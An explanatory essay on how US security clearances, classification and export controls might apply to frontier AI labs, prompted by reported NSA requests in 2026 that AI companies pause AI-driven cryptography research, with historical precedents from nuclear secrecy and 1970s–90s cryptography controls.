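# Security clearances and access restrictions for frontier AI research: can governments keep pace?

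## What is a security clearance, and what else can a government restrict?

A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with classified information up to a given level. Classified information is information a government has formally marked as secret, which only cleared people with a need to know may see. Governments built their clearance systems for their own employees and contractors, mainly in defence and intelligence. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) was developed mostly outside those systems. A few private companies, the leading ones American, now build AI that can find weaknesses in software and encryption, and most of that work requires no clearance.

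Governments are looking for ways to control who may work on such systems, who may use them and who may learn what they have found. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has been considering a clearance requirement for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Whether clearances can provide that control depends on how people get them and what the law requires them for.

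### One application, from job offer to monitoring

Suppose an AI company has won a contract to install its software on a secret military network and wants a particular engineer on the project. The engineer cannot apply for a clearance. The employer must put the engineer forward, and can do so only after deciding that the job requires access to classified information under a classified contract, according to DCSA's *FAQs*, guidance for company security officers from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. The company also cannot clear people in case they prove useful later. The federal industrial security rule, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, limits requests to the minimum that the contracts demand and forbids "a cache of cleared employees". A company can start the process for someone who has not yet joined, but only after that person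 has accepted a written offer.

*The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues), a guide that the research organisation RAND prepared for the US government, divides the procedure into as many as six steps. First, an agency or a cleared contractor sponsors the engineer. The engineer then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire that requires, among other things, a ten-year employment history with no gaps. The engineer usually gives fingerprints too. The company's security officer checks the form for completeness and may not use it for anything else. The sponsoring agency then runs quick database checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. If nothing worrying turns up, it may grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time.

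In the full background investigation that follows, an investigator verifies the form, searches records and, where the level requires it, interviews the engineer and people who know the engineer. DCSA carries out more than 95 per cent of these investigations. For a Top Secret clearance, it also runs checks on the engineer's spouse or live-in partner.

A different official, the adjudicator, makes the decision. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, set the standard. They were issued by the Director of National Intelligence, who heads clearance policy as Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. The adjudicator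 must weigh the "whole person", considering good and bad evidence together, including how serious and recent any misconduct was, how old the applicant was at the time and how likely it is to happen again. An old debt does not necessarily rule out a clearance. But trouble under a single guideline can be enough for a refusal, and the adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

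Foreign influence is probably the guideline that matters most for AI laboratories, because their staff are international. A relative, friend or business partner abroad becomes a concern when the tie creates a heightened risk of pressure or inducement. The adjudicator considers which country is involved and whether it is known for seeking American secrets. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour. An adjudicator would therefore weigh a brother in Beijing differently from a brother in Toronto, though neither automatically disqualifies an applicant. An engineer whom the government turns down can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, cross-examine witnesses and then appeal to a board, whose decision is final.

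After approval, the engineer undergoes continuous vetting, a set of automated checks that run throughout a person's employment. They cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records and matters specific to the agency. The engineer must also file an updated questionnaire every five years and report worrying behaviour, including that of colleagues. Until recently the government instead reinvestigated people every five to ten years and learned little about them in between. At a 2023 hearing, published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), Senator Mark Warner said the old model was based on the assumption that people would stay in government for life, and complained that a Top Secret clearance used to take more than two years. The reform he described, Trusted Workforce 2.0, also reduces the tiers of vetting from five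 to three.

### Levels, need to know and citizenship

Completing this process makes the engineer eligible for access to classified information but does not grant it. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classification across the US government, a person may see classified information only after a favourable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a finding of need to know. Need to know means that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Curiosity and general usefulness to science do not qualify. A cleared cryptographer at an AI company who wondered whether the NSA already knew of some attack would therefore have no right to an answer.

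The same order sets three levels by the harm to national security that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information is a designation that admits people with Top Secret clearance to particular compartments, one at a time, and is not a fourth level. The compartments are typically built around intelligence sources and methods. The Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons, has its own names for clearances. According to the tiers in the eCFR, its L clearance requires the same kind of investigation as Secret, and its Q clearance requires the same kind as Top Secret. The department applies the same thirteen guidelines as other agencies.

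Britain's main clearances are the Counter-Terrorist Check, for people with access to possible terrorist targets; the Security Check, for regular access to Secret material; and Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a lighter pre-employment screen, comes before them and is not formally a clearance.

Only US citizens can hold an American clearance, though naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as those born in the country. The government may grant a foreigner a Limited Access Authorization if they have rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs and no cleared or clearable American is readily available. Holders may not see Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data, intelligence, communications-security information or anything that officials have not approved for release to their own country. Most classified work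 on code-breaking would fall under one of these exclusions, so the authorization is of almost no use to a foreign cryptographer.

### The company needs a clearance too

Our engineer's clearance would be useless if the employer had none. A facility clearance is the government's finding that an organisation, whether a company or a university, is eligible for access to classified information; DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* describes the agency's part in issuing these clearances and monitoring the firms that hold them. The conditions are in the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. As with individuals, a company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and it must need the access for a legitimate government purpose. It must exist under US law, be located in the United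 States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme must all hold clearances. (An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages what they can reach.)

If a foreign investor has the power to direct a company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets, the company is ineligible for a clearance until it has dealt with that power to the government's satisfaction. A board resolution may be enough for a small shareholder with no board seat, but an investor with board seats may require an agreement that puts a cleared outside director on the board. AI companies raise very large sums from investors around the world, so they may face this problem however trustworthy their researchers are.

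Every stage of the clearance process depends on a government need. An agency has secret work, a company takes it on, and the company's staff apply for clearances because the work requires them. A separate programme clears some staff at private operators of critical infrastructure, but it does so to let officials share secrets that the government holds. SEAD 4 also covers "sensitive positions", whose holders could harm national security without seeing classified information, but these positions are all within an agency or in support of one. Neither clearances nor the rules for sensitive positions cover a researcher who studies encryption with a company's own money and computers.

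### What the United States may classify

In most cases, the US government cannot classify frontier AI research. Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if all four of the following conditions are met. The official must have classification authority, which belongs to the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials to whom they delegate it. The information must fall into one of the listed categories. Its release must threaten damage that the official can identify or describe. And the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced.

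A private laboratory's AI might discover a practical way to break a widely used cipher. Cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security are both on the list of categories, and the damage would be easy to describe. But the finding would not be classified, however dangerous, because the government does not own or control it and did not produce or pay for it. Even if the NSA had made the same discovery years earlier and classified its own account, that document would stay secret without making the laboratory's independent work government information.

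The government's position changes once it is involved in the research. If an agency commissions the work, the results are produced for it. If agency staff test a model themselves, their write-up is a government document from the start. Contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they believe needs classification must protect it and send it promptly to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A single contract does not turn everything a company does into government information, though. The Obama administration's order does not define "control", so a laboratory that develops a test jointly with an agency might argue with it over who controls the results.

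Officials must count doubt against the applicant in a clearance case, but they must leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security, though a method for breaking a widely used cipher would hardly qualify. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate, stricter rules for nuclear weapons data.

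The NSA's idea faces a legal difficulty. A clearance lets its holder see classified information, so if a laboratory's cryptographic research is not classified, nobody legally needs a clearance to read it or carry it out. To require clearances, the government would have to bring the work under contract, persuade the companies to agree, or find authority in another law.

### People, information and models

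Personnel vetting restricts who can do sensitive work. It covers any check of a person's background, finances, conduct and foreign ties before or during that work, whether by a government or an employer. A company can screen its own researchers without using security clearances, but it has no access to intelligence files and cannot give anyone the right to see government secrets. Vetting also doesn't restrict outsiders, so a customer with a sufficiently capable model might repeat a vetted researcher's discovery at home.

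Limits on information apply to the finding itself, and classification is the strictest. A government can also ask a laboratory to delay a paper or leave out the working details, or it can include a right of review in a research contract. These limits keep a finding secret only until somebody else discovers it.

Limits on models work differently again. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best abilities of its time, and an unreleased model is one that a laboratory uses or tests internally but has not offered to the public. A government can seek to test a model before release, or to limit it at first to chosen users. Neither measure necessarily restricts the laboratory's own staff, who may already be doing research with the unreleased version. Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Once a developer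 has published the weights for anyone to download, there is no practical way to recall them.

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. In AI, they long concerned chips and the machines that make them. In 2026, the US Commerce Department also used them to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, as Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* recounts.

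Export controls can also apply when nothing crosses a border. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, US law treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A manager in San Francisco who shows a controlled design to a French colleague has exported it to France and may have needed a licence. Permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status do not count as foreign persons for this purpose, and published research generally falls outside the rules. Companies manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may reach the controlled technology and under what conditions, often with special badges, escorts and separate work areas.

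Deemed-export rules bind even private companies that have never held a government contract, which gives governments an advantage that clearances don't. But the rules are much cruder. The licence depends on the technology and the person's nationality, so two American colleagues can discuss a design freely even if one of them would never pass a background check.

### Who does what

Responsibility for all this is scattered. Horizon, whose fellowships place technical specialists in government, describes the American bodies that deal with frontier AI, and six organisations matter most here:

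- The NSA gathers signals intelligence and defends classified networks, and its director decides which systems are "covered frontier models", the US label for models that pass a classified threshold of cyber ability.
- The NSA's AI Security Center works with willing companies to protect frontier technology, which can include help with vetting their staff.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
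- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.
- DCSA investigates people for clearances and decides which companies may hold them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to make them safer.

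## Why did the NSA ask AI companies to pause cryptography research?

The NSA appears to have asked for the pause because AI companies warned that their models were improving faster than expected at mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on LessWrong (interstice, 2026), reports that the private conversations began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to stop.

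Most public information about the pause comes from anonymous sources, and the NSA did not reply to Reuters' questions about it. But the sources agree on the main points, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that their models found weaknesses and that the companies told the government.

### The pauses

Anthropic seems to have stopped first. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report of 6 December based on two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Anthropic's research had been on hold since October. Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. Reuters gave no date for OpenAI, but The Information had reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told researchers in mid-November to stop using its AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough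 could "melt the internet". Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) summarises The Information's story.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the news came out piecemeal. The Information wrote about OpenAI at the start of the week but, judging by later summaries, did not mention the NSA's role. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the pauses. Axios and Reuters followed on 6 December, and Reuters also named Google.

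Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei, writing on the same day, found it unclear whether all of them had. The scope of the pause is also unclear. Anthropic shared new cryptographic results with outside experts on 16 November and published them on 30 November, weeks after its pause had supposedly begun. It may have finished that research before October, or the NSA may have had no objection to it. The NSA continued its own research. According to the Times, it had spent recent months running AI-driven stress tests of cryptographic standards, and it guarded the results closely.

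### What Anthropic published

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets a website prove that it is genuine. Most of it now uses either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem about points on a curve. Both protect web traffic, online banking and card payments (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but governments and companies have spent years preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist such machines.

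The main American replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards that use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security depends on how hard it is to find particular points in it. Anthropic's four papers of 30 November were about lattices. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company had used unreleased versions of its model Claude to find the results.

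Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that published a review on the day the papers came out. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mostly concerns a new quantum computer attack on module lattices, which consist of *k* blocks of size *n*. If *k* stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than the exponential growth that mathematicians hope for from a hard problem. Enlarging *n* to strengthen such a system would therefore add much less security than designers had thought.

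The two NIST standards instead hold *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks. Since the number of blocks, *k*, appears in the exponent of the attack's running time, extra blocks still make the attack much slower. The new method is also worse than the old ones at the sizes people use. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what an attacker needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation than that but are still far from practical.

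Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. CIRG expected somebody to improve the quantum attack soon, but could not say whether improvements would ever reduce the resources needed in practice to break the standards. It advised organisations to continue the switch, because a quantum computer could break today's older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly.

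So the published work gave the government little reason to halt anything. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### What the laboratories kept back

The NSA was worried about other findings, which the companies had shared privately with the government. On 2 December the agency told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, including the government's classified networks, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revealed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic,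 endorsed the faster switch.

Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies had anticipated.

Much of the NSA's advice was routine, such as telling operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and adopt a newer version of the protocol that secures web connections. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, pointed out that some deadlines were already close, with new purchases for national security systems required to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order earlier in 2026 had also brought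 the federal deadline for completing the switch forward from 2035 to 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they explained that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a routine software patch would not remove them. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and have no connection with Anthropic's lattice papers. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The companies did not mention a pause, but they said that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings,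 and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the weak algorithms. Nor have they said whether the discoveries only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the systems completely, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. He told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, concerned other algorithms in current use, and posed no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) relayed the interview in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

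Everything more specific is inference or hearsay. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critique by the cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian, collects several such accounts. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, suspected an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256, one of those curves, was broken. But two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the common form of RSA. An attack that works on elliptic curves but not on RSA would fit nearly all of these reports, if Prince's advice was a precaution, but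 nobody who has seen the findings has publicly confirmed it.

Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack beats the security level it was meant to have, even if the attack is too slow for anyone to read the traffic. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^110 would count as a break but would still be far too slow for any existing computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

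Valsorda's guess shows how hard it is to warn people while keeping the secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance instructed operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Valsorda based his guess on which methods the agency had flagged, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. Ordinary users learned too little to judge their own risk, and Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that knocks important systems offline.

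### What the NSA has proposed

The NSA requested the pause, and by early December it had also shared a set of proposed rules with the companies. Reuters' two sources described three of those rules.

The best-known proposal would require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A laboratory's own discoveries are not normally classified, and the companies paused their research when the NSA asked, so relying on their consent may be the agency's easiest option.

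Classifying the research would mainly hurt foreign staff. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for Americans. One of the sources told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then bar them from reading it. A research contract with the NSA might be enough to subject their work to classification rules.

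The agency is also considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding in AI-backed code-breaking. OpenAI and Anthropic say they already reported their discoveries to the government promptly, so the rule would require them to do what they now do voluntarily. A less cooperative company could no longer go straight to the public or to the maintainers of the vulnerable software.

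A first look is contentious because the NSA has a double role, and an unpublished weakness in a common cipher is as useful for eavesdropping as for defence. The US government decides whether to disclose or keep such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Soghoian regards as lopsided. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the laboratories found them, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

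The remaining proposal would limit how well commercial AI users can find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic have already started on this, promising in their joint statement to add more safeguards to commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". That wording seems to allow a student to work through a textbook cipher, or a company to check an obscure system of its own. It is unclear whether the NSA would set the same limit.

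The New York Times reported that the NSA also asked the laboratories to confine any remaining research to a small, dedicated team that coordinates closely with the agency. This would make a clearance rule easier to carry out, since a company would need to put forward only a handful of people, not a whole department. But it would also leave very few people to check the work. CIRG had asked for nearly the opposite, urging AI laboratories to work with the wider community of cryptographers and to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Knowing which attacks failed helps anyone choosing a cipher, and a team that works in secret cannot share that knowledge.

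Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intends these rules as formal government requirements, how the government would impose them, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography. Soghoian's claim that the NSA has "already shut down" the laboratories' research goes further than its source, which reported that the companies paused the work at the agency's request. Compulsory clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when an earlier attempt at control failed.

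### Theft or rediscovery?

The first argument for restrictions is that they reduce the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, VandeHei reported, and the laboratories are responsible for their own security. Stopping the research limits how much there is to steal, and a small team is easier to guard than a large company. Any delay also helps defenders, who need years to replace the encryption in banks, power grids and government networks. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking" and considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an encryption crisis. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that the agency's influence goes beyond cryptography.

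On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and described encryption as something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. Altman thought the government was right to decide for itself how companies conduct the work and "who sees what when". The day before, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, had more gently described cooperation between the companies and the government as essential to national security, in a statement quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

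Soghoian expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, wrote in the same week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and added that "American labs are not the only research labs". OpenAI has endorsed the government's right to decide, but it is unlikely to support a long pause.

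How much a pause achieves depends on whether a rival is more likely to steal an attack or discover it independently. The joint statement offers limited evidence for independent discovery. Two companies working separately found weaknesses in existing cryptography, and their phrase "in recent months" implies that they did so within months of each other. A third laboratory with equally good models could probably find such weaknesses too. However, the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and both used unreleased models that may be well ahead of anything in China.

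In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that consumers, businesses and the government would be more exposed if researchers could not look for vulnerabilities. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried to break it and failed, and the two companies gave the same reason for testing their models. Castro also doubts that the NSA is the right agency to oversee this research. It once secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating cryptographic keys, which damaged confidence in the government's role, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that large companies and independent experts also expect controls on research to hurt national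 security.

These objections apply more strongly to a lasting ban than to a short pause. A few months of silence while operators replace the weakest algorithms is close to what security researchers already do when they report a flaw to a manufacturer and withhold the details until it has a fix. The NSA has not said how long it wants the pause to last. AI researchers and cryptographers at the companies are already frustrated, according to Reuters' sources, one of whom said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. The source also said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the delay equals about two thirds of the American lead, although those estimates measure general ability and may be a poor guide to who is ahead in code-breaking.

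## Have governments restricted private science before, and did it work?

The US government has restricted privately developed science several times since the Second World War, but it has rarely kept the results secret for long. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, partly because building them requires scarce materials and heavy industry as well as knowledge. In cryptography, officials had weaker laws and relied on researchers' goodwill. Outsiders usually caught up within a few years, although one important code-breaking method stayed secret for about sixteen years.

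### Nuclear data and the hydrogen bomb article

American nuclear secrecy began in April 1940, when physicists in the United States agreed among themselves not to publish work on nuclear fission that might help Germany. The Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that their names had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The House Committee on Government Operations recounted this episode in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), which examined how far officials could control ideas the government did not own.

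Congress put nuclear secrecy into law in 1946 and rewrote the law as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Anything that fits this definition is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private researcher produced it with private money and nobody has marked it secret. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'* that the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The Act therefore gives officials a power over nuclear research that they lack over a private laboratory's work on encryption.

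The Progressive, a magazine, tested that power in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and the magazine sent a copy to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government went to court.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) blocked publication of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But the article contained ideas he could not find in any public source, and he thought they might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. When the defendants argued that other countries would get the bomb eventually, Warren answered that there are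 moments when "time itself may be very important", and gave the example of Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to change the outcome of the war. He also reasoned that a later court could correct a wrongful injunction, whereas wrongly allowing publication could lead to a nuclear war, which no court could undo.

In a second opinion that June, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren refused a request to lift the injunction. But the order bound only the magazine and its staff. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much the same design. The government gave up its case, and The Progressive published the article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according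 to *The H-Bomb Case*. The defendants paid about $250,000 in legal costs, and no higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

The injunction failed, but nuclear secrecy in general was more successful. Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. How much secrecy contributed is hard to say, because each of those countries also needed reactors, enrichment plants and hundreds of specialists. By contrast, someone who learns how to break a cipher needs only a computer, although it may have to be a very large one.

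### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every kind of technology, but only when somebody applies for a patent. Patent examiners compare each application with lists of sensitive subjects and show likely matches to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The agency can renew the order every year without limit.

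Most patent secrecy orders fall on people who already work with government secrets. In fiscal 1979, the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 orders, according to hearings in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1981). Of the applications placed under orders, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived. Orders can last for decades. *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that Gerald Ross applied in 1977 to patent a way of defeating radar jamming and received the patent in 2014. The government had 5,520 orders in force at that time.

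In 1978, two secrecy orders went to outsiders. One went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device with support from a federal research grant. The order, which the NSA had requested, reached him on 21 April. It required him to name everyone who had seen the work, although his department might have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it. Newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in print. He added that the NSA could not have sought an order if Davida had simply published in a journal.

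At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners. Time reported that the device cost about $100, far less than its competitors, and that the inventors had turned down research contracts and consulting work from the agency. According to a declassified agency history, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the NSA's research and communications-security branches had opposed an order. One senior official wrote that so much of the technology was public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations branch wanted the order, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai went to the press, and the Patent Office lifted the order in October. The Army later rejected the inventors' $2.5 million claim on the ground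 that nobody had ever withheld their patent.

One of the two orders against outsiders ended within two months and the other within six, and Inman complained that the fuss had helped sell the scrambler. The NSA then made a board of senior staff approve every request for an order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

The law has survived largely because nobody has tested it. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for disobeying one. More than 41,000 orders since 1945 had led to only 29 claims for compensation. Decades later the government paid some Michigan inventors $63,000, which ended a lawsuit that might have threatened the law, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*.

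### Asking cryptographers to cooperate

Inman wanted stronger powers than patent law provided, and told the journal *Science* in 1978 that the NSA would like authority similar to that in the Atomic Energy Act. Academic cryptography was growing quickly, and an earlier attempt to slow it had failed. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). The researchers, including Martin Hellman, presented their work anyway, and Senate investigators concluded that the employee had acted alone.

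Inman turned to persuasion. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group that included Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. Because the evidence was secret, the lawyer asked members to assume that open research could sometimes endanger national security. They voted seven to one to consider some form of review before publication. Their final report, published in a computing journal as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981), recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA. A committee would hear disagreements, but authors could ignore the NSA's advice and publish. Davida wrote a dissent. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau compared the arrangement to what had happened to physicists at Los Alamos and described mathematicians as free from restraint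 "until now".

The scheme depended on the consent of everyone who saw a paper, not only its author. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two ciphers. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The AI companies' pause in 2026 relies on the same kind of consent.

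A National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 1982 that "security through secrecy" would chill research and weaken American technology so much that it would damage security. Universities won a formal promise of openness in September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. It states that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the work unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

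Directive 189 would protect an AI company much less than a university. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes this from proprietary research. Research that a company keeps to itself for commercial reasons is outside the definition. The directive is also only a presidential policy, so a president can replace it.

### Export controls and the Clipper chip

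Export law gave the government more control over products than over papers. Until late 1996 the State Department treated most encryption as a munition, alongside missiles and tanks. Companies could export mass-market software easily only if it used short keys, typically of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, found the key to a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle time on ordinary computers.

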